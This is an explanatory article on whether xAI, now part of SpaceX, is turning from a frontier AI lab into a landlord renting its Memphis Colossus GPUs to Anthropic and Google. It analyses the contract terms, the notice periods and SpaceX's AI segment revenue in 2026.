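# Is xAI becoming a data-center landlord rather than a frontier AI lab?

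## What is xAI, and what did Martin Alderson argue about it?

xAI is the artificial intelligence business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. It develops the Grok family of language models, runs the social network X, and operates Colossus, a group of very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built Colossus to train Grok. Since May 2026, however, SpaceX has rented much of it to two of xAI's competitors: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google. In June 2026, days before SpaceX first sold shares to the public, the analyst Martin Alderson wrote that xAI was starting to resemble a property company with an AI lab attached.

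### GPUs, training and inference

A language model is a network of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They run text through the network, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

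Both jobs consist of a huge number of simple calculations. The leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Activant Capital's *Sizing the market for AI compute* (2026). An ordinary processor works largely in sequence and would take far too long, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of these calculations at once. Nearly all the GPUs in Colossus come from the American company Nvidia. The industry calls this kind of processing capacity "compute" and measures it in GPUs or in the electric power they draw.

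A GPU can usually either train models or run them for users, so a company that owns GPUs has to divide them between its next model and its current one. If other companies are short of GPUs, it can also rent some out.

A frontier lab is a company whose own models are at or near the best in the world. There is no official list of frontier labs. SpaceX claimed that status for xAI in May 2026, when it called Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before its initial public offering (IPO).

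### From xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk and eleven researchers founded xAI in March 2023 and released the first version of Grok that November. They started well behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tried to catch up by building more compute, faster. In 2024 xAI converted a former appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 and had the first group of GPUs running in 122 days. It then built Colossus 2, which is larger. According to SpaceX, the two sites together could draw about 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. xAI has kept building since, and Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put its target for the end of 2026 at a total of close to 1.44 million GPUs.

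Musk meanwhile combined several of his companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, which Musk already owned, for $33 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026). The purchase gave xAI an audience for Grok, a live stream of text and some advertising income. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, also for stock, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

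SpaceX took on a business with large losses. In 2025 its AI segment, which combines xAI and X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, more than half of it from advertising. The research side was also unsettled, and by the end of March 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left.

xAI's name has changed repeatedly, as has its ownership. When it announced its agreement with Anthropic on May 6, 2026, it was already calling itself SpaceXAI, and Musk said that month that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company. In October he promised to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. SpaceX has called its AI segment the Super Intelligence segment in its accounts since the third quarter of 2026. All of these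 names refer to the business that began as xAI, whose contracts SpaceX signs and whose accounts it files.

### Alderson's argument

In May, before Alderson's post, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that Musk was starting to give up the race for the best model in order to become "the landlord of AI". Alderson explained the reasoning at greater length in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, which drew 467 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to Tech Stackups. A REIT, or real estate investment trust, is a company that owns property, earns its income from rent and pays most of that income to shareholders.

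Alderson began with Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve. Demand for Claude peaks when the European afternoon overlaps with the American morning, so Anthropic had begun to count usage in those hours more heavily against subscribers' limits, hoping some would work at other times. Alderson thought this could help only to a limited extent because demand was growing so fast. He expected that Anthropic would eventually have to ration usage further, which could send users to OpenAI and Google.

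xAI had what Anthropic lacked. Under the agreement of early May, Anthropic got the use of Colossus 1, with about 220,000 GPUs drawing 300 megawatts, for a fee that Alderson gave as rising to $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could then reverse its restrictions. A month later SpaceX disclosed a similar agreement with Google, for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month.

Alderson estimated that the data centers cost around $40 billion to build. The two fees total $2.17 billion a month, so the rent would cover that in about 18 months. He called the deal "ludicrously profitable" if taken at face value. His calculation left out depreciation and running costs, though he separately estimated that electricity would be at most about 1 percent of what Anthropic was paying. He also expected even the older GPUs to still be worth having after 18 months, because he thought the shortage would last.

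Alderson weighed three explanations for such a deal. The first was financial engineering. SpaceX was about to go public, large contracts with famous customers would raise its value, and Google, as a major shareholder, stood to gain from a higher price. He noted a similarly suspect motive in Musk's court fight with OpenAI, since helping Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI. The second explanation was a real shortage of compute. Data-center projects were running late almost everywhere, he wrote, and even OpenAI's flagship site in the United Arab Emirates was under threat from Iranian drones, which had already hit other data centers in the country. The third was that xAI had a real advantage in construction, having built Colossus 1 in months when the largest cloud companies usually take years over a project.

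He concluded that each of the three explanations was partly true and that the IPO's success would depend on how true each one was, but he did not try to measure this. The explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the deals. A shortage explains the price Anthropic and Google were willing to pay, and fast construction explains why xAI had GPUs available when others had none. The IPO might explain the timing. None of them explains why xAI could do without the GPUs, and Alderson was much less sure about that.

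Alderson wrote that the rentals left Grok "in an odd spot" because capacity meant for it was going to a direct competitor, and that this looked like "a serious retreat" from the frontier. When the Anthropic agreement came out, the Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick had similarly called it "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quoted Mollick's post alongside Musk's answer that he had been comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

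But Alderson also offered a more innocent explanation, that xAI might have built too much. If fewer people used Grok than the company had planned for, it would have idle GPUs and could rent them out while it kept trying to train a better model. The rentals would then be a sign of weak demand for Grok, and little evidence of whether xAI still means to compete. Alderson found it hard to say which explanation was right, and harder still because of Cursor, a company that makes a popular AI tool for programmers. In April SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute and work with it on models, and took an option to buy it. SpaceX completed the purchase in August for $60 billion in stock, which it would have had little reason to do if it were fully abandoning AI models.

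### What was known in June, and what was a guess

Much of what Alderson relied on was public. Anthropic made its shortage of computing capacity plain when it announced the new capacity and the end of the peak-hour penalty together in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX disclosed the monthly fees in its filings with the American securities regulator. Google's stake in SpaceX was also public, and Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* pointed out that a Google executive has sat on SpaceX's board since February 2015.

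Alderson attributed Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month to Colossus 1 alone, but SpaceX had written in its prospectus that the agreements covered capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". Plenty of others missed this too, including the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. He had at first dismissed the talk of xAI abandoning Grok as a misconception because he thought xAI was keeping Colossus 2 for its own work, but on June 11 he added a note that Anthropic had booked capacity there as well. That booking weakens Musk's reassurance, since Grok's training was supposed to be safe at Colossus 2.

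It also undermines Alderson's guess about which chips each company gets. Google's fee is roughly $8,400 per GPU per month, while Anthropic would be paying about $5,700 if its fee covered only the 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1. Alderson inferred from these prices that Google was probably getting GB200s, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip, while Anthropic had mostly older H100s and H200s, though he said this was speculation. The passage of SpaceX's filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) refers to "approximately 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs" without specifying a model. Colossus 1 also has some GB200s, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). And once part of Anthropic's fee pays for GPUs in Colossus 2, nobody can work out its price per GPU from the published numbers, so the comparison can't show whether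 Alderson was right about Google's chips.

The $40 billion building cost was also an estimate, and probably a high one for what stood in Memphis at the time. SpaceX reported about $26.5 billion in capital spending for its AI segment from the start of 2023 to March 2026. A lower cost would shorten the payback, but the larger risk is that the tenants can leave. Alderson believed that both contracts had an initial lock-in period, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Google's lock-in runs until the end of December 2026, but when SpaceX described Anthropic's contract in the prospectus, it mentioned only the 90 days' notice and no lock-in. The 18-month payback therefore assumed that both customers would stay, though neither had promised to stay that long.

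The 122-day construction figure comes from SpaceX and covers the first group of GPUs, which went into an existing building. Alderson applied it to all of Colossus 1.

Alderson's weakest premise was about demand for Grok. He wrote that there was "no doubt" that it was well behind projections, but he cited no projections, and xAI had not published any. The best outside evidence was an estimate from Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, who told Roytburg in May that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. That gap makes it plausible that xAI had idle GPUs, but it doesn't show whether xAI had planned for many more users or had built Colossus 1 mainly for training and then moved the training elsewhere.

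### Two questions in one

Google is a good reason to doubt the implication in Alderson's title that a company moving toward being a "datacentre REIT" must be moving away from being a "frontier lab". Google develops some of the world's best models and also supplies compute to Anthropic on a scale far beyond anything in Memphis, yet nobody takes this as a sign that it is leaving the frontier. Anthropic's May announcement listed an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

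It is better to ask separately where xAI's money comes from and whether its lab still competes. SpaceX's accounts and contracts can show the sources of its income, which could be mostly rent even if Grok were the best model in the world. Whether the lab competes depends on how good Grok is and on whether xAI has kept enough GPUs and enough capable people to improve it. The lab could fall behind even if xAI rented out no machines.

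## What have Anthropic and Google agreed to rent?

xAI's rent comes from contracts that SpaceX calls cloud services agreements. The customer pays a fixed monthly fee, and SpaceX reserves a set amount of compute for it. Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from short summaries that SpaceX and Anthropic wrote for investors. The summaries changed several times between May and October 2026 as the companies added capacity and disclosed more. Press reports therefore disagree about the price, the number of GPUs and the date on which a customer may leave.

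### Anthropic's contract of May 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on May 3, according to Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that analyzes both companies' filings. Anthropic announced the deal three days later without giving a price. SpaceX's prospectus, published on May 20, listed a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower, undisclosed fee for May and June while SpaceX handed over the machines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total in its headline. The 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029 cost $43.75 billion at the full price, and the two cheaper months account for the rest.

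Anthropic gets complete, working computers for this fee. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of the prospectus dated June 1, lists about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors, storage and the fast network that connects them. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

Some reports of the deal give 220,000 GPUs and others 325,000 because they count different sites. Anthropic's first announcement covered only Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, then announced on X that the company would add GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's figure of 325,000 covers both sites, so about 105,000 are probably at Colossus 2, though SpaceX has not published the split.

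Based on the larger count, the average price is about $3,850 per GPU per month. That is less than half the price Google agreed to pay, but the average covers both older and newer chips.

On June 1, SpaceX also changed its description of the exit terms, adding that either company could give 90 days' notice only after an initial three-month period. Alderson was therefore right that Anthropic's contract had a lock-in, though a short one. Counting from early May, either company could have given notice in August and ended the contract in early November.

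Anthropic therefore had to pay much less than the headline figure. Six months at the full fee would be $7.5 billion, and the reduced fee in May and June lowers that further. In early June, Cape Fear Advisors gave a maximum of $3.8 billion, but it had counted only the notice period and left out the three months before it.

### Musk's 180-day lease

In a May 28 post on X, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. He wrote that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and that the company "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. He added that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's".

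This description and the May 2029 end date are both accurate. The contract fixes a price for three years but binds each side for about 180 days, made up of three months of lock-in plus 90 days' notice. Musk's post was closer to the full terms than the May 20 prospectus, which left out the lock-in.

It is harder to check who asked for the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described an exchange of letters that began the day after Musk's post. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements along with its prospectus. SEC rules require a company to file even a routine contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it.

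SpaceX's lawyers answered on June 1 that the business did not depend on Anthropic. They wrote that if the agreements ended, SpaceX could easily find other customers during a shortage or use the capacity for its own models. They also argued that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence, and that SpaceX had sought the clause in negotiations partly for this flexibility.

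The letter supports Musk's account, and a statement to a regulator deserves more weight than a post on X. But SpaceX needed the exit clause for its legal argument, so it had a motive to present the clause as its own idea. Anthropic also had reason to want a short commitment, because it was waiting for cheaper long-term capacity from other suppliers. Both companies may well have asked for the clause.

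SpaceX wrote in its June 1 filing that the arrangement permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". The filing mentions no way to take the GPUs back other than giving notice, so Musk would have to wait at least 90 days. By October, SpaceX had instead rented Anthropic much more capacity and agreed to a later date for the first possible notice.

### Google's contract of June 2026

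SpaceX signed its agreement with Google on June 5 and disclosed it the same day, a week before its shares were due to start trading. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with the processors, memory and other parts they need. This comes to $30.4 billion over 33 months. SpaceX was to hand over the machines in stages through September, again charging a reduced fee that it did not disclose.

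Google presented the deal as temporary. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*, Google called it "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, where demand had exceeded the company's expectations. SpaceX did not specify which data center Google would use.

Google's contract has a delivery deadline, while SpaceX's summaries of the Anthropic deal mention none. SpaceX had to provide all the GPUs by September 30, 2026, with a one-month grace period. If any were still missing after that, Google could end the agreement immediately or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. The difference would make sense if Google was renting machines that SpaceX had yet to install. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic took it over, whereas Cape Fear Advisors thought much of Google's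 capacity, about a fifth of a gigawatt, might have to be new.

Either party can end the Google contract on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so it could end on about April 1, 2027 at the earliest. In SpaceX's filings, the December 31 date applies only to Google, though The Next Web gave it for Anthropic too. If Google gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe six months' rent, or about $5.5 billion.

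It is unclear whether SpaceX met the September deadline. On its second-quarter investor call on August 4, SpaceX (2026) said that its capacity had grown from 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. At that pace it could have added 0.2 gigawatts for Google in time, provided it had not already promised the new machines to someone else. On October 29, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Google "pays about $920M" a month, which would imply full delivery. However, she cited a June article about the contract's terms, so she may only have been repeating the agreed price.

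Google probably received most of its GPUs, because a failure to deliver them would have let it end the agreement at the end of October, and there has been no report that it did. A partial delivery would be much harder to detect, since Google could have accepted fewer GPUs at a lower fee without either company announcing it.

### Anthropic's larger deal

Anthropic disclosed a much larger commitment on October 26, when it filed for its own IPO. It had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May, and would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms "extending into 2029". The fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is roughly two and a half times the monthly fee in the original contract.

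SpaceX had not announced this. According to Cape Fear Advisors, none of its filings between the final prospectus of June 12 and the end of October mentioned Anthropic by name. In August SpaceX told investors only that customers could generally give notice after an initial period of "a number of months", which could describe both the old and the new terms.

Anthropic's $120.5 billion total includes what it has paid since May as well as the $3.1 billion a month it will pay from December 2026. Without the earlier payments, it would take almost 39 months from December to reach the total, ending in early 2030. Cape Fear Advisors did not know the fees for the months before December, so it tried a range of fees from the old price to the new one. On those assumptions, Anthropic would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029.

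SpaceX's accounts allow a narrower estimate. Bloomberg has identified Anthropic as the customer that brought SpaceX about $1.5 billion in the second quarter and $5.0 billion in the third. If Anthropic then paid $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion a month in October and November, it would have spent $10 billion to $13 billion before December, and the remainder would last until October or November 2029.

The original contract was set to end in May 2029. If that date still holds, Anthropic would spend at most about $106 billion, and at least $14 billion of the stated maximum would never come due. The wording could mean either that the companies extended the contract by about half a year or that "up to" includes capacity Anthropic may never take.

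More than four fifths of the money still to come depends on whether Anthropic stays. The notice period is still 90 days, but neither side can give notice before January 2027 under the first agreement or March 2027 under the second. The first could therefore end in early April and the second at the end of May. Anthropic has not disclosed how the $3.1 billion divides between them. Anthropic has to pay about $12 billion from December onward if nearly all of it falls under the first agreement, and about $19 billion if nearly all of it falls under the second.

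Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. In an amended IPO filing of November 2, it wrote that it had received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a significantly higher cost than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the short-term supplier, but the amount equals SpaceX's revenue from its largest customer in that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors assumed in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX contracts first.

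That may not happen as early as April. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments are for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. If much of the cheaper capacity is that far off, Anthropic will be free to leave SpaceX months before it can do without the GPUs.

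### The extra $6.7 billion

On the August 4 call, Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said the company had signed another $6.7 billion in cloud services revenue since the start of July. He said the revenue would come in over six months and begin to build up in October. He did not name the customer.

The timing suggests that the customer is Anthropic. Six months from October end in March 2027, when the lock-in on one of Anthropic's agreements also ends, so SpaceX may have counted only the revenue that the customer could not cancel. Anthropic also expected to start paying the full fee in December, which is consistent with deliveries starting in October.

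The sums are compatible too, but only if the $6.7 billion is part of the increase. Anthropic's fee rises by about $1.85 billion a month over the original price, which would come to $7.4 billion from December to March alone. But some of the increase must have started earlier, because Anthropic was paying an average of about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter, up from the original $1.25 billion. The rise from there to $3.1 billion a month would bring in $5.7 billion between December and March. That leaves $1 billion of the $6.7 billion for October and November, which is plausible for two months of gradual delivery.

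The $6.7 billion is more likely than not part of Anthropic's larger deal, so adding it to the $120.5 billion would probably count the same money twice. But the evidence doesn't prove that the customer was Anthropic. Another company could have signed a six-month contract at the same time, and Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, spoke on the call of "a broader set of customers". SpaceX's fourth-quarter accounts may help, because American companies have to disclose any customer that provides a tenth or more of their revenue.

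### Cursor and the Pentagon

Cursor also got compute from SpaceX under their April agreement, but it was never a tenant in the same sense. SpaceX expected to train Grok on data from programmers' use of Cursor, according to its June 1 filing. If SpaceX had ended its option to buy Cursor, it would have owed the company $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred fee for services. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, so Cursor's use of Colossus is now internal.

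The Pentagon is an important customer of SpaceX's other businesses. Shotwell said in August that SpaceX had won more than $6 billion in American government contracts in the second quarter, but she described them as communications and sensing work for Space Force programs. Nothing in her description suggests that the Pentagon rents GPUs in Memphis.

SpaceX wrote in June that it expected to sign more contracts like Anthropic's, but the only large outside compute customers it has disclosed are Anthropic, Google and the unnamed customer from August.

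### The contracts in December 2026

At the agreed prices, Anthropic and Google will together pay about $4.0 billion a month from December, or $48 billion a year, but both could have stopped renting by June 2027.

| Customer | GPUs | Fee | Runs to | Notice possible from | Earliest end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (two agreements) | About 325,000 in June, before the larger deal | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December 2026 | 2029, month not disclosed | January 2027 and March 2027 | Early April and end of May 2027 | Cape Fear Advisors |
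| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million a month since October 2026, less if SpaceX delivered fewer GPUs | June 2029 | After December 31, 2026 | About April 1, 2027 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Unnamed, probably Anthropic | Not disclosed | $6.7 billion over six months from October 2026, probably included in Anthropic's fee above | About March 2027 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | SpaceX |

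## How much of SpaceX's AI revenue is now rent?

Rent made up at least two thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment in the third quarter of 2026, and probably closer to three quarters. A year earlier, the segment had hardly any rental revenue. SpaceX doesn't publish a total for rent, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the company discloses about its largest customers.

### From heavy losses to a small profit

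SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments. Space launches rockets, and Connectivity is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service. The AI segment combines xAI's business with X and, since August, Cursor.

In 2025 the AI segment had the lowest revenue and the highest costs of SpaceX's three segments. *Financial Review* (2026), a compilation of figures from SpaceX's prospectus, splits the segment's $3.2 billion of revenue into $1.84 billion from advertising and $1.36 billion from "AI Solutions & Infrastructure", the line in which SpaceX now also counts rent. The segment's operating loss was $6.4 billion, and its capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, was $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment had revenue of $818 million, an operating loss of $2.47 billion and capex of $7.7 billion.

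Anthropic's first payments came in the second quarter, and the segment's revenue tripled to $2.56 billion. On its August investor call, SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of this to the new cloud services agreements, more than 90% of the increase over the first quarter. The operating loss halved to $1.26 billion.

At first, SpaceX spent very little extra to earn the rent. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, went from a loss of $0.61 billion in the first quarter to a profit of $1.15 billion in the second, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That improvement of about $1.76 billion roughly matched revenue growth of $1.74 billion, because SpaceX was already paying to run many of the GPUs. The operating result, which includes depreciation, improved by only $1.2 billion.

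In the third quarter, the AI segment's revenue tripled again, to $7.56 billion, and it made its first operating profit, $431 million. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, noted that analysts had expected revenue of only $6.47 billion. The segment was now larger than Connectivity and brought in just over half of SpaceX's $14.58 billion in total revenue.

The AI segment was still far less profitable than Connectivity, which made $2.37 billion on revenue of $5.25 billion. The AI segment's costs had almost doubled in three months, from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion. Those costs include Grok's development, X, Cursor and the data centers, and SpaceX doesn't report a separate profit for rentals. The rental business may therefore be earning much more than the segment's $431 million, with the difference spent on Grok.

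The AI segment's capex was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That brings its capex for the first nine months of 2026 to about $40 billion, compared with revenue of $10.9 billion.

### Customer B

SpaceX has to disclose its largest customers' shares of revenue, but it can leave out their names. It calls the largest one "Customer B".

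In the third quarter, Customer B provided about $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue and two thirds of the AI segment's. In the second quarter, it provided $1.52 billion, or 19.5 percent of SpaceX's $7.81 billion in revenue and about 60 percent of the segment's. Nearly all of the $1.6 billion in new infrastructure revenue in the second quarter therefore came from Customer B.

Bloomberg's report that Customer B is Anthropic relied on one unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, Stanciuc wrote. Cape Fear Advisors called the connection "sound and short of certain", because no SpaceX filing identifies Customer B as Anthropic.

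SpaceX reports that Customer B accounted for 24.2 percent of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, or about $6.55 billion. The amounts for the second and third quarters add up to almost exactly that, so Customer B must have brought in next to nothing from January to March. That rules out the US government, which has been a large customer for years, and fits a company whose contract began in May. Google's contract is too small, because even its full fee would be only $2.76 billion a quarter. The second-quarter amount is about 60 percent of two months at Anthropic's original full price, which is plausible for the reduced fee in May and June. It would be very surprising if Customer B were anyone other than Anthropic.

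| Period | AI segment revenue | Operating result | Capex | Revenue from Customer B | Customer B's share of the segment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion | $12.7 billion | None | 0% | *Financial Review* |
| First quarter 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion | About zero | About 0% | *Financial Review*, Cape Fear Advisors |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion | $1.52 billion | 59% | SpaceX, Cape Fear Advisors |
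| Third quarter 2026 | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion | $16.4 billion | $5.03 billion | 67% | EconoTimes, Cape Fear Advisors |

### The remaining third

Excluding Customer B, the segment had $2.53 billion of revenue in the third quarter, including $538 million from advertising on X. The other $2.0 billion or so came from rent paid by Google and smaller tenants, Cursor's sales since August, and subscriptions to Grok and X.

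Google's part was probably modest. SpaceX was still handing over GPUs to Google, and Bret Johnsen had said in August that the announced Google and Anthropic deals would begin to ramp up late in the third quarter or in October. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026) reports that only two customers each provided more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter, and the second was probably a group of US government agencies. If so, Google paid less than $1.46 billion, a tenth of the total.

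KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters report, listed Reflection AI, a much smaller AI developer, as a third tenant alongside Anthropic and Google. It did not give the size of Reflection AI's contract.

Second-quarter revenue helps set a ceiling on the total rent because SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. The segment's revenue that quarter, excluding the new cloud contracts, was about $960 million. If advertising was roughly half of this, as its level in other quarters suggests, subscriptions and other sales were $400 million to $500 million. If those sales did not shrink over the summer, rent in the third quarter was at most about $6.6 billion, or 87 percent of the segment's revenue.

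Cursor's sales, which SpaceX has not published, lower that ceiling further. A reasonable guess for the rental share is three quarters. That would mean about $640 million from Google and the smaller tenants, and about $1.35 billion from Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions together.

### Why Grok's revenue can't be separated

SpaceX reports Grok's revenue and rent on the same line. 黄 (2026) reported in *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓？* that this line grew from $359 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.02 billion a year later. SpaceX attributed the growth to cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but did not say how much each contributed.

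Even a separate line for subscriptions would not show how much Grok earns. In August Johnsen spoke of growth in "Grok and X subscription revenue" as a single item. He also credited part of the growth in advertising to new AI features in X's ad system, so some of Grok's value to the company may appear as advertising revenue. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, programmers may also pay for Grok through a Cursor subscription.

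The second-quarter figures limit how large Grok's direct sales could have been. Subscriptions to Grok and X together can hardly have exceeded $500 million, a fifth of the segment's revenue. Antoine Chkaiban estimated in May that Grok's sales were less than $1 billion a year, or less than $250 million a quarter. At that level, Grok would have provided about 3 percent of the segment's revenue in the third quarter. Grok's sales may have grown since, because SpaceX released a stronger version in July, but they would have to grow many times over to rival the rent.

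The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstated the role of GPU rental by attributing the AI division's second-quarter revenue "almost entirely" to it. Rental did account for almost all of the growth, but about 37 percent of the revenue still came from the older businesses. In the third quarter, Customer B accounted for about 70 percent of the growth, and a mix of Google, Cursor and Grok accounted for the rest. Growth therefore depended slightly less on Anthropic than in the second quarter, even though Anthropic's share of the total rose.

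### The $100 billion target

In August SpaceX predicted that its annualized run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. That requires $8.33 billion of revenue in December across all three segments. Musk told investors that the target was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would reach it if it "basically did nothing". Johnsen was a little more careful. Fortune (2026) reported that he considered the target within reach because of the cloud contracts and the purchase of Cursor, which had not yet closed.

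The promise was large for a company that had brought in $12.5 billion in the first half of the year. Peers pointed out in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX had also burned $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, about twice its revenue for that quarter. S&P Global (2026) noted that SpaceX repeated the target but gave no formal forecast for the third quarter or the full year.

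SpaceX's third-quarter results were better than analysts expected. Revenue averaged $4.86 billion a month, an annual run rate of $58 billion. To reach a $100 billion run rate in December, SpaceX would need 71 percent more revenue that month than its third-quarter average.

Anthropic and Google can supply a large part of the increase, since their combined fees at full delivery, about $4.0 billion a month, are almost half of what SpaceX needs. If Connectivity keeps adding about $1 billion each quarter, it would bring in around $2.2 billion in December. Launches would add roughly $0.6 billion and advertising roughly $0.2 billion if both stay near their third-quarter levels. Together with the fees from Anthropic and Google, that makes about $7.0 billion.

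SpaceX would then need another $1.3 billion in the month from Cursor, Grok, X subscriptions and smaller tenants. In the third quarter those sources averaged less than $0.7 billion a month, including whatever Google paid. Some growth is certain, because SpaceX owned Cursor for only part of the quarter, but revenue from these sources would have to at least double. If it doesn't grow, SpaceX will end the year at a run rate of around $90 billion.

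This estimate counts the extra $6.7 billion of cloud revenue announced in August as part of Anthropic's larger fee. If that revenue comes from another customer, it would add an average of $1.1 billion a month, which would close nearly the whole gap and make Musk's confidence look well founded.

SpaceX appears to be close to its target but not safely past it. The fourth-quarter accounts will combine October to December, so nobody can check the result unless SpaceX publishes December's revenue separately. A run rate is also a poor forecast when nearly half of it comes from two customers who can leave during 2027. Headline contract values are unreliable for the same reason. Anthropic and Google would pay roughly $74 billion if they stayed to the end, but SpaceX counted less than a fifth of that, $14.1 billion, as contracted sales from the agreements it signed in the second quarter. That is close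 to what the two would owe before they could leave.

### Dependence on one customer

The report about Customer B worried some investors. 杨 described doubts about the stability of SpaceX's revenue at a time when Wall Street was losing confidence in neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs. 杨 also noted that Anthropic has agreements with other neoclouds, including Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX's shares fell 0.9 percent that day and another 1.7 percent in after-hours trading, a mild reaction to news that investors could largely have guessed.

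SpaceX has depended on a large customer before. One customer, probably the US government, provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025 and 16.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's share is already twice that and still rising. If SpaceX hits its target in December, Anthropic will provide 37 percent of that month's revenue, and a larger share if SpaceX falls short.

In October, Musk wrote on X that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted that only a few of more than 200 neoclouds would survive, but argued that SpaceX was in a different position because of Starlink and its rocket launches.

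He has a point about borrowing. Connectivity earned about 85 percent of SpaceX's operating income in the third quarter, and a lender can count on that money whether or not Anthropic stays. That matters because SpaceX has large building plans. According to Gerut, Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha research service expected SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

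But Starlink's profits are not large enough to replace Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic had paid nothing in the third quarter and costs had stayed the same, SpaceX's operating income of $2.79 billion would have become a loss of about $2.2 billion. From December the rent is nearly twice as large, at $9.3 billion a quarter. Without Anthropic, SpaceX would save some electricity on idle machines, and it told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers for them.

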